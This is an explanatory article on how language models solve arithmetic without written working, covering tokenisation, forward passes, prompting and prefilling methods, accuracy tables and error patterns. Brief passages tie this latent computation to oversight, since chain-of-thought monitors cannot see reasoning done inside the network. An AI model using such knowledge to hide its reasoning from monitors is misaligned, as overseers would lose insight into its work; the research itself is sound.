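# Arithmetic and maths problems answered by language models with no written working

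## What does it mean to answer a maths question with no written working?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the question "What is 47 times 86?", it can write a number straight away or work through the multiplication line by line first. The intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer are called its chain of thought, which the user may not be able to read. In direct-answer mode, the model has to give its final answer without writing any steps first, so any multiplying, adding and carrying has to happen inside the network.

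Arithmetic is useful for studying how models answer without written working because every problem has one right answer and a schoolbook method with familiar steps. Answering this way also matters for oversight, because developers who read a model's chain of thought to check on it want to know how much it can work out without one. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and others, addresses this question.

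### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, before the network receives it. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or part of a number. The network is a stack of layers, with 32 in Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and 94 in Qwen3-235B, a large one from Alibaba. At each layer, every token position has a hidden state, a vector (an ordered list) of numbers, usually thousands, that represents that position. Attention heads in the layer bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a block of simple units, called neurons, transforms the result.

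After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass and produces one token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again.

Within a forward pass, each layer can use results only from the layers before it. If layer 20 works out a carry, layers 21 and above can use it, but layer 5 has already finished. A serial step, which needs the result of an earlier step, must therefore happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many serial steps a pass can perform. If the model writes the carry as a token, the next pass takes it as input and every layer can use it.

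A chain of thought works in this way and needs no separate machinery. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of adding a request for an explanation to a prompt. The reply then opens with a sentence introducing a step-by-step answer, and ordinary next-word prediction produces the steps. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 23% to 91% when it could write its steps. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), without written steps all the internal computation has to go through a single position and leaves no written trace. That description fits an answer one token long, but longer answers are more complicated.

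### The working that a direct answer leaves out

To multiply 47 by 86 on paper, a pupil multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other and arranges the four products in columns by place value.

- Units: 7 × 6 = 42. Write 2, carry 4.
- Tens: 4 × 6 = 24 and 7 × 8 = 56, which make 80. The carry of 4 brings this to 84. Write 4, carry 8.
- Hundreds: 4 × 8 = 32. The carry of 8 brings this to 40, which goes in front.

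The answer to 47 × 86 is 4042. None of the four partial products depends on another, so a network could in principle retrieve them all in the same layer. The carries must be added in sequence, because the tens total of 84 includes the 4 carried from the units, and the hundreds total of 40 includes the 8 carried from the tens.

There is also a problem of order. The pupil finds the final 2 first and the leading 4 last. A model writes from left to right, so it has to start with the digit that the paper method reaches at the end. In this example the hundreds column alone would suggest a 3, since 4 × 8 is 32, and it takes the full carry of 8 to turn that into a 4. (A rough estimate, 50 × 80 = 4000, also gives a leading 4 with no carrying at all. A correct first digit is weak evidence about the method behind it.)

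Long multiplication of two four-digit numbers involves multiplying each digit of one by each digit of the other, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 partial products. These fall into seven columns. From right to left, the columns contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 partial products, and any carry is added to the next column. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 partial products.

### How a number becomes tokens

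The tokeniser affects how much of this the first forward pass has to compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 split a number into three-digit tokens from the left, with any one or two remaining digits in a shorter token at the end, according to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of long addition by Bie, Dick and colleagues. They infer that Claude Opus 4.1 uses the same scheme, because Anthropic's token-counting service adds one token for every three digits or part of three. Google's Gemma 3 gives each digit its own token, and they find strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 does too. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the early Llama models and Qwen among the families with single-digit tokens, and the newer Llama models among those with tokens of up to three digits.

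| Number | Three-digit chunks from the left | Single digits | Passes needed to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 578 | 578 | 5, 7, 8 | 1 or 3 |
| 4042 | 404, 2 | 4, 0, 4, 2 | 2 or 4 |
| 12345678 | 123, 456, 78 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3 or 8 |

In the 4042 example, a model with three-digit chunks has to produce "404" in its first pass, so it must get both carries right before writing anything. A single-digit model needs only the leading 4 at that point and can work out the other digits in later passes.

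When a number is chunked from the left, a token's place value depends on how many digits come after it. The token "123" stands for 1230 in 1234 but for 12,300 in 12345. In the sum 1234 + 56789, the first token of 1234 is "123", which is in tens, and the first token of 56789 is "567", which is in hundreds. *IGC* (2025), which studied this scheme in Llama 3.1 8B, argues that this dependence on length makes place value much harder to learn.

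In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested how much it matters whether numbers are split into chunks from the left or from the right. They added commas to the numbers, so that 1234 became 1,234 and the chunks lined up from the right. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on addition from 75.6% to 97.8%, with no change to the model. A low score without written working can therefore reflect how the digits were split, as well as any weakness at addition.

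### One answer, several passes

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, use 347 + 231 to show how much of an answer different models produce in one pass. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to three digits, so it must produce "578" in one pass. Gemma 2 can produce only "5" in the first pass, and adds the 7 and the 8 in later passes. The researchers argue that the two kinds of model learn fundamentally different tasks in training, even though the sums look identical to the user.

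A direct answer comes from a single forward pass only when it is one token long. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, which take three passes if the model writes them in three-digit chunks and seven or eight if it writes them singly. The sum of two 100-digit numbers, the longest that Bie and colleagues tried, takes 34 passes in chunks and at least 100 in single digits. Every pass after the first has the digits already written in its input. Those digits are part of the answer, so they do not count as a chain of thought, but a model that "answers immediately" may still spread the work over many passes. No later pass can change a digit once it is written, even if the leading digit is wrong.

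Researchers who want to study exactly one forward pass have to choose problems whose answers fit in a single token. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) kept every operand and result for Llama 3 8B between 0 and 1000, the range in which that model uses one token per number.

### Enforcing the mode

Chat models tend to explain their answers, so an experimenter has to prevent it. The simplest way is to instruct the model to give only the answer. Bie and colleagues asked for the sum and added "Write just the answer." Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, used a stricter prompt that asked for the number alone, in a fixed format, and explicitly forbade explanation and reasoning. He also placed ten example problems, each followed only by its answer, before every question to give the model a pattern to continue.

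Many recent models have a setting that switches reasoning off. Prefilling is a stricter method, in which the experimenter writes the start of the model's reply, for example "Answer:", so that the next token must begin the answer. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) combined the strict prompt and the ten examples with switching reasoning off and, where the model allowed it, prefilling.

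Ward and colleagues constrained the format of each reply to leave no room for reasoning before the answer. For models that reason in a marked-off block, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) erased or replaced the block's contents and then forced an answer, without letting the model reopen the block.

Some of these measures work much better than others. In one set-up, Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write out a meaningless count before answering, and about 60% of its replies contained worked steps despite the instruction. Prefilling cut that share to below 1%. Solved examples also matter. Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.0% on four-digit multiplication with no examples and 90.6% with ten, so the zero mostly reflects the prompt rather than the model's ability to multiply.

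Direct-answer mode is easy to confuse with the "non-thinking" mode that many products offer. Non-thinking mode removes the separate block of reasoning before the reply, but the model can still reason in the reply itself. Given a multiplication problem, it may write out the partial products before the answer, which is a chain of thought. Greenblatt makes this point about a related paper on repeating the prompt, which appears to have tested models with their thinking switched off but still free to write before they answered. A benchmark score labelled "non-thinking" may therefore not measure how well a model answers without written working.

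Filler tokens are a borderline case. They are meaningless text, such as a count from 1 to 300, that the experimenter places between the question and the answer. The answer still counts as direct because the filler contains no steps, but the filler gives the network extra positions with their own hidden states. Scores with and without filler therefore measure different things.

### What can spoil a measurement

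Hidden reasoning is the hardest problem to rule out. Outsiders reach most commercial models through an API, an interface that returns only what the company chooses. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that disables reasoning, so Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) prefilled the reply and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The post warns that this unusual format may have lowered the scores, and that there is a small chance they are far too high. *AI-rithmetic* relied on telling models to write just the answer. Its models include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can reason before they reply, so some of its correct sums may have involved hidden reasoning.

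Discarding replies that contain written steps biases the sample towards easy questions, because models break the instruction not to show working more often on hard ones. Baherwani and colleagues measured 67.4% accuracy for Opus 4.5 on chained arithmetic when about 60% of its replies were discarded for this reason, and 57% to 58% when almost none were. The APIs of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 do not permit prefilling, and the paper marks their results with an asterisk. For Opus 4.6, it reports an increase from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler tokens, but this deserves little trust because the model wrote out steps in roughly 90% of its replies when it had to produce the filler itself.

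A model's score can even depend on where it is hosted. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the four-digit products right on the researchers' own machines and 99.3% of the same products right through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.

Tool use is easier to spot. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually computed the sum with a short Python script, so its accuracy reflected Python's arithmetic more than the network's. The remaining errors came from replies in which the model skipped the tool or miscopied its output.

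A remembered answer can also look like a calculated one, mostly on published problems. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 correctly answered 80% to 90% of the problems in several well-known competition sets with no working, and that its accuracy was unrelated to their difficulty. A model that was solving the problems would do worse on the harder ones, so he took this as strong evidence of contamination, meaning that the problems and their answers had been in the training data. He then assembled a less familiar set. Randomly generated sums mostly avoid this problem, at least when the numbers are long enough that few of the exact sums can have appeared before.

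A lucky guess is most likely when there are few plausible answers, and unlikely when the answer is, for example, an eight-digit product. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) describes a competition problem that a model answered correctly, with 80, although nothing in its written reasoning led to that answer. The paper explains that guessing can work on such problems because their answers are usually whole numbers.

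To mark each reply, Bie and colleagues removed the commas, picked out the string of digits closest to the true sum, and accepted it if it matched exactly. If the true sum is 1234, this rule accepts a reply that gives 1234 first and 9999 as its final answer. The rule is sensible for a study of where addition fails, because it keeps formatting quirks out of the error count, but it can only raise the measured accuracy.

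Flaws in a test can also understate a model's ability. Ward and colleagues point out that being forced to answer briefly may be unfamiliar to a model whose training rewarded long reasoning, so they treat their estimates as a lower bound. The same model might score higher with better prompts.

### Looking inside

Accuracy figures cannot show how a model arrived at its answer. To find out, researchers change the network's internal values or try to read them, mostly using three techniques.

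Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run, to see how it affects the output. In an example from Baeumel and colleagues, the model is computing 347 + 231 = 578. When the experimenters replace the values of its units-digit neurons with those from a run on 261 + 512 = 773, the output becomes 573.

Ablation means switching off part of a model to see what depends on it, often by fixing that part at its average value over many prompts. When Nikankin and colleagues ablated everything outside a chosen set of components in Llama 3 8B this way, the model kept 96% of its performance on one-step problems. They attribute this performance to a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that together select the answer.

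A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the final answer, from a model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain the quantity, but the model may not use it, as Baherwani and colleagues caution about their own probes.

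## How long can the numbers be before accuracy collapses?

Without written working, language models can add much longer numbers than they can multiply. Errors in addition become noticeable at around 20 digits, while many large models get more than a quarter of four-digit multiplications wrong. These experiments mark an answer as correct only if every digit is right, which is demanding for long numbers. For example, if a model gets each digit right 99.3% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, only about half of its 100-digit answers will be completely right.

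### Addition

Bie and colleagues tested addition at every length from 1 to 100 digits. At each length they generated 100 sums of two random numbers, or 10,000 sums per model. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code, and Gemma 3 27B. None of the other prompt wordings they tried raised accuracy significantly.

Not all of these results count as direct answers. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B have no hidden reasoning stage, and Claude Opus 4.1 reasons before answering only if the user turns that feature on. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models may have reasoned without showing it, so their scores are best treated as upper limits on their accuracy when answering directly.

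As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except the one that ran code. Most models made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Bigger models generally did better, but beyond 50 digits even the best were far less reliable than a pocket calculator.

The paper plots accuracy by length as curves, and its counts of particular mistakes give a rough estimate of the overall error rate. The researchers found 17,971 wrong answers in which the model misaligned the digits or mishandled a close carry, a column whose digits add up to 9 or 10. These errors made up at least 55.6% of every model's mistakes, so the total must be between about 18,000 and 32,000. The models attempted 60,000 or 70,000 sums, depending on whether the count includes the version that ran code. Averaged over all lengths, they got between a quarter and just over half of the sums wrong.

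Accuracy does not always fall as numbers get longer. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so it could be more accurate on a 60-digit sum than on a 59-digit one. A 60-digit number divides evenly into three-digit tokens, while a 59-digit number leaves a two-digit token at the end.

Much smaller models can also add fairly long numbers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined 10-digit sums in models with about 4 billion parameters (values set during training) and 12-digit sums in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes the error rates in that work as very low, except in columns where the amount coming from the right was nearly enough to cause a carry.

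### Multiplication in large models

Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 large models the same 1,000 multiplications, each of two random four-digit numbers. They chose four digits because most models get more than 90% of three-digit products right without reasoning, and they considered five-digit products too hard for frontier models. The scores below are from prompts with ten solved examples and no filler tokens.

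| Model | Developer | Correct answers | Reply prefilled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 99.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 98.5% | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 96.0% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 92.0% | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 77.0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 71.8% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 70.6% | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 69.6% | Yes |
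| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 65.7% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 61.0% | Yes |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 42.2% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 33.2% | No |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu AI | 31.5% | Yes |

The researchers warn against reading these scores as a ranking because they could not control how each provider ran the models, which affected the results for Qwen3.5-397B. Scores also depend on the prompt. In other runs in the same paper, Qwen3-235B scored between 40% and 57% with no solved examples, and between 64% and 70% with ten.

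Discarding replies may have inflated the scores of the three models without prefilling. GPT-5.5's result needs the most caution, because the model was also almost perfect on a chained arithmetic test where no other model scored above 62% without filler. It is either far ahead of the rest or doing reasoning that the experimenters could not see.

Small differences in the table mean little. The paper describes its margins of error as 95% confidence intervals, but for most models they match one standard error on 1,000 problems. A true 95% interval would be about twice as wide, or about three points either way for a score near 70%, so Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B are effectively tied.

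The larger gaps are harder to explain. Tokenisation cannot account for all of them, because Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B both read numbers one digit at a time and still score 30 points apart. Newer versions don't always do better either. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, even though the lack of prefilling would be expected to help it.

Filler tokens changed accuracy only slightly. When the researchers inserted a count from 1 to 100 before the answer, accuracy rose by 10 points to 81.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, by 7.3 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and by 5.7 points for Llama 4 Maverick. It fell by two or three points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

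Researchers at the University of Chicago report that models still scored below 1% on four-digit multiplication after standard fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.

### Multiplication in small models

Bolton and colleagues tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications. Each prompt was just the two numbers with a multiplication sign between them and an equals sign at the end. The models could write at most 10 tokens, and the longest products had seven digits, so there was no room for working.

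The problems ranged from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The researchers used every possible pair of numbers up to two digits by two, and random samples of larger pairs.

| Model | Correct answers, all sizes together |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% |

The collapse is hard to see in these averages because almost half of the problems multiply two two-digit numbers, and fewer than a quarter have at least three digits in both numbers. Gemma-4-E2B got 40% of the two-digit by two-digit products right, but only 2.6% of the three-digit by three-digit products and 0.8% of the three-digit by four-digit ones. Its overall score implies that it got nearly all the easier products right.

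Qwen3.5-2B was more accurate, scoring 66.6% on the three smallest sizes combined. But it scored only 26.5% on products of two three-digit numbers, which the large models usually get right.

### Why multiplication is so much harder

Adding two four-digit numbers takes four column additions, while multiplying them takes 16 digit products. For eight-digit numbers, the counts are 8 and 64. The work of addition grows in proportion to the number of digits, *n*, and the work of multiplication in proportion to *n*². *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to explain why large numbers cause much more trouble in multiplication than in addition.

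Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, because zeros remove much of the work. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) point out in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* that the number of non-zero digit products equals the number of non-zero digits in one operand times the number in the other. Multiplying 4000 by 3000 involves one non-zero product, 4 × 3, while 4321 × 3987 involves 16.

Multiplication also produces larger carries than adding two numbers, where each carry is 0 or 1. Bolton and colleagues give the example of 99 × 99, where the tens column contains 81 + 81 plus a carry of 8 from the units. The total is 170, so the column passes on a carry of 17.

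The same calculation works for longer numbers. If both numbers consist of *n* nines, the column with the most products has *n* products of 81 and produces a carry of 9*n* − 1, or 26 for three-digit numbers and 35 for four-digit numbers.

Carries affect accuracy even among numbers of the same length. Bolton and colleagues sorted their problems by how many columns produced a carry. For example, 40 × 22 = 880 has none and 99 × 55 = 5445 has three. At every size with enough carry-free problems to compare, accuracy fell as the number of carries rose.

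Addition also suits a model that has to write the leftmost digit first. To know whether a column will receive a carry, the model usually needs to look only one column to the right. If the digits there add up to 8 or less, they won't produce a carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, they will. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on columns further right, but with random digits that happens only one time in ten. Looking two columns to the right is enough 99% of the time.

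Multiplication has no such shortcut. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the carry into a column can be as large as 35, and it can change both that column's digit and the next carry. The model can estimate the leading digits from the approximate size of the numbers, but not the middle digits, which depend on several digit products and on the carries from every column to their right.

### What if every step had the same chance of error?

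A simple formula helps to separate the effect of having more steps from the effect of each step becoming harder. If a calculation has *n* steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets them all right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% chance of error per step, accuracy is about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100.

Bie and colleagues apply this formula to addition and treat close carries as the only steps where the model can make an error. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add to 9 and 9 add to 10, so about one column in five is a close carry.

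The next table uses a 1% chance of error for each close carry in a sum and each digit product in a multiplication. Real models may have different error rates for the two, but using a single rate isolates the effect of the number of steps.

| Digits in each number | Close carries in the sum | Sums correct | Digit products | Multiplications correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 99% | 25 | 78% |
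| 10 | 2 | 98% | 100 | 37% |
| 20 | 4 | 96% | 400 | 2% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 2,500 | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 82% | 10,000 | under 0.1% |

A model could be equally reliable at each step of addition and multiplication and still fail at multiplication with much shorter numbers. If each step had a 1% chance of error, accuracy on addition would be 81% at 20 digits, 60% at 50 and 36% at 100.

To test the formula, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries. Such sums are typically about 75 digits long. They set *p* to match each model's accuracy on those sums, then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first error. If *p* were 5%, for example, the formula would predict that 46% of the answers have no error, 5% go wrong at the first close carry and 3% at the tenth.

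The predictions were often close, particularly for Gemma 3 27B, which suggests that a model's chance of error stays roughly constant as it works through a long sum. However, several models were less likely to make an error at the last close carry.

The test does not show that the chance is the same in 20-digit and 100-digit sums, because all the sums had the same number of close carries. It also left out answers with other kinds of mistake. Most of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from misaligned digits, so the formula may not describe how their overall accuracy falls.

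In multiplication, accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts. Gemma-4-E2B gets 40% of two-digit by two-digit problems right. Each problem requires multiplying four pairs of digits, so this score corresponds to an error rate of about 20% per pair. The last column below shows the model's predicted scores on larger problems at that rate.

| Size | Digit products | Gemma-4-E2B's accuracy | Prediction |
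|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 digits | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 × 3 digits | 6 | 18% | 25% |
| 2 × 4 digits | 8 | 11.6% | 16% |
| 3 × 3 digits | 9 | 2.6% | 13% |
| 3 × 4 digits | 12 | 0.8% | 6% |

Accuracy falls by more than three-quarters between the 2 × 4 and 3 × 3 rows, even though both sizes give answers of five or six digits and 3 × 3 needs only one more digit product. One difference is that the middle column of a 3 × 3 multiplication has three digit products to add, while no column in a 2 × 4 multiplication has more than two. This suggests that the difficulty comes partly from adding up a taller column and handling its carry, as well as from the number of products.

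Qwen3.5-2B shows a milder version of the same pattern. Its scores imply an accuracy of at least 63% on two-digit by two-digit products. From that, the formula predicts at least 35% on three-digit by three-digit products, but the model scored 26.5%.

Patil and colleagues cite an older result from Dziri and others in which GPT-4's accuracy fell much more sharply, from 59% on three-digit products to 4% on four-digit ones. The formula predicts 39% at four digits. Part of the gap may come from tokenisation, because GPT-4 reads a three-digit number as one token but splits a four-digit number into two.

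Differences in difficulty between problems cannot alone make accuracy fall faster than the formula predicts, because they make the curve flatter. If a model never erred on half of the problems and had a 10% chance of error per step on the rest, its accuracy would level off at 50% as the number of steps grew, instead of approaching zero.

So either each step becomes less reliable in longer problems, or the model has to do work that the count of digit products leaves out. Both are plausible, because longer numbers mean larger carries and columns with more digits to add, while the model has the same number of layers to handle them and has probably seen fewer long products in training.

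### Are five-digit products really out of reach?

Baherwani and colleagues say that five-digit multiplication exceeds what frontier models can do without a chain of thought, but they give no scores for it. If the chance of error per digit product stayed the same, going from four-digit numbers (16 products) to five-digit numbers (25 products) would reduce Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy only from 72% to 60%. Gemini 3 Flash would fall from 96% to 94%, and Qwen3.5-397B would stay at about 99%.

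The true figures are probably lower, because accuracy falls quickly in other multiplication tests. Even so, a model that gets 99% of four-digit products right would fail on almost all five-digit ones only if it hit an abrupt limit.

Balter and colleagues measured the difficulty of a multiplication as the total number of digits in both numbers times the total number of non-zero digits. Two four-digit numbers without zeros score 64 on this scale, and two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100. At a score of 100, their fitted curves for typed numbers give an accuracy of about 1% for GPT-5.4, 3% for Grok 4.20 and 8% for Qwen3-VL-235B.

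The paper does not say that the models had to answer at once, so its scores may not be for direct answers. They are still useful as upper limits on direct-answer accuracy, because any written working should have raised them. If a model fails on five-digit products when it is free to write steps, it is unlikely to succeed without them.

High scores under the same conditions are much less informative. Balter and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a difficulty of 100 and began to falter only at about 360, roughly the level of two ten-digit numbers. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models, which suggests it worked through the problems at length.

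Patil and colleagues' prompt required step-by-step working, so their multiplication scores are not direct-answer results. They also accepted any answer within 0.5% of the true one, so 4025 would count as correct for 47 × 86, which is 4042. GPT-4o mini scored 100% on eight-digit products, but a model could pass by getting only the first few digits right.

A newer test appears to contradict the five-digit claim. In *LLM Mental Math*, sanand0 (2025) asked many models to do seven multiplications, five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers.

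However, sanand0 says some of the models in the test broke a problem into parts or double-checked their results, so they evidently had room for working. The problems also have unusually regular digit patterns, such as 1,234 × 5,678 and 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, and some may have appeared in training data.

The apparent improvement since 2025, when no model solved the nine-digit problem, is uncertain too. The original answer key was wrong because JavaScript had rounded the 18-digit product, and sanand0 did not rerun the older models after correcting it.

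The claim may also be out of date, because Baherwani and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. That month, Subramani gave Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 24 puzzles that required several facts or deductions in a row, and told them to answer immediately. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every puzzle and far better on many, although the API reported no reasoning tokens for either model. None of the puzzles involved multiplying long numbers, so the results do not show whether Astra can do five-digit multiplication.

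## What do the wrong answers look like?

If a pupil writes 3242 for 47 × 86 instead of 4042, a teacher can tell that the pupil forgot to add the carried 8 to the 32 in the hundreds column. Researchers study the wrong answers of language models in the same way, but with less certainty, because they do not know whether the model uses the pupil's method.

### Some digits take much less work than others

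In 47 × 86 = 4042, the last digit depends only on 7 × 6 = 42, because the other three partial products are multiples of 10. Rounding the two numbers is enough to find the first digit.

The middle digits have no such shortcut, because they depend on most or all of the partial products and on the carries.

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to multiply three- to five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. Accuracy was above 95% on the first and last digits of the answer but fell to about 10% on the middle digits of the longer products.

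To explain the pattern, they calculated how often a digit of the answer comes out right when most of the input digits are set to zero. Two input digits are always enough to get the last digit right, but the middle digits need many more. They conclude that the models first learn shortcuts that use few digits, then more complicated ones, and never learn the multiplication algorithm.

The pattern is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, because a model that carried out long multiplication with occasional slips would also do worst on the middle digits, where there are the most products to add and carries to pass on. Its slips would rarely change the first digit.

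### First digit right, last digit wrong

Older models without this special training had more trouble with the last digit than the first. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, tested Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all released in 2023. They ran each problem 100 times, randomly switching off about 10% of the network's internal values each time. They took the share of runs that gave the right digit as the model's confidence in that digit.

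One test problem was 592 × 392 = 232,064. Both Llama 2 models gave the first digit, 2, with high confidence. They gave the last digit, 4, in only about 20% of runs, although finding it only requires multiplying 2 by 2. When given the first five digits, 23206, the smaller model got the last digit right twice as often, and the larger one more than three times as often.

The table gives their averages for the shortest and longest problems.

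| Model | Problem size | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with the correct earlier digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 × 2 digits | 81% | 52% | 64% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 × 5 digits | 87% | 11% | 25% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 × 2 digits | 84% | 78% | 82% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5 × 5 digits | 86% | 13% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 × 2 digits | 97% | 74% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 5 × 5 digits | 99% | 22% | 55% |

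This is the opposite of what long multiplication would lead us to expect. On paper, the last digit is worked out first and no later step changes it, while the first digit depends on carries from the rest of the calculation. Supplying the earlier digits should not help with the final 4 either, because it doesn't depend on them.

Gambardella and colleagues think the models probably round the numbers, so that 592 × 392 becomes 600 × 400 = 240,000, which starts with the right digit. Rounding usually gets the first digit right, but it fails when the product lies close to a point where that digit changes, as it does between 316 × 316 = 99,856 and 317 × 317 = 100,489.

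It is less clear why the earlier digits help. The researchers suggest that a model's hidden states differ depending on whether the text so far is correct, and that a model that has made one mistake tends to make more. Another possible explanation is that the model loses track of its position in the number, which can make it get the last digit wrong even if it can calculate 2 × 2. In the 592 × 392 test, the most common output in the sixth position was the end-of-text marker, so many of the answers were too short.

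These results call for some caution because each average covers only ten problems, and the method suits only models that had values switched off at random during training. The researchers had to infer that the models they tested were trained this way. Training can also overcome the weakness, since the last digit was among the first things that Deng and colleagues' models learned.

### Misaligned columns and close carries

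In long addition, many of the mistakes large models make look like failures in lining up the columns or carrying, two steps of the schoolbook method. Bie and colleagues attribute 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors to these two causes, along with 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's, 77.5% of GPT-4o's, 62.9% of GPT-5's, 60.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 55.6% of Gemma 3 27B's.

A misalignment error is an answer whose leading digits, at least, would be right if one of the numbers were shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If the model shifts the first number one place left, to 5,555,550, it gets 5,679,006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum with a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

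To find close carry errors, the researchers looked at the first wrong digit from the left in each answer. If that digit was one too high and the column to its right added up to 9, the model had carried when it should not have, as in an answer in the thirties for 10 + 19, which is 29. If the digit was one too low and the column to its right added up to 10, the model had missed a carry, as in an answer in the twenties for 11 + 19, which is 30.

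Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, unlike those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Close carry errors usually left most of the answer correct, but a misalignment could make all of it wrong. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the true sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

The misalignments appear to be related to tokens, since the models usually shifted a number by exactly one token. That was three places for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which read numbers in three-digit chunks, and one place for the Gemini and Gemma models, which read single digits. As the numbers got longer, the rate of misalignment also rose and fell in a three-digit cycle in Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5, but not in the single-digit models.

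The single-digit models misaligned numbers more often overall, so three-digit tokens are not necessarily worse. Long tokens may help, provided that a leftover token of one or two digits does not disrupt the alignment.

In Bie and colleagues' test on sums with 15 close carries, the chance of an error often stayed roughly constant along the number. It should have risen if the model were gradually losing track of a long calculation, so the model probably works out each carry separately.

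Models also make close carry errors when they write out their working. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers trained small Qwen and Gemma models to multiply four-digit numbers with written steps. They inspected the mistakes by hand and found that carry errors in columns that added up to 9 or 10 were one of the main categories.

Models also get individual digits wrong when they write the whole answer as one token. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports tests of Llama 3 8B on sums of several numbers with totals of up to 1000. When the model added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the units digit. If the correct total were 578, a typical error would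 be 478 rather than 575. A rough estimate would not produce that pattern, so the model probably works out each digit at least partly separately from the others.

### Carry potential

*The Shape of Addition* proposes that a language model works with a continuous quantity, the carry potential, instead of the whole-number carry of the schoolbook method. The carry potential is the sum of everything to the right of a column, measured in units of that column.

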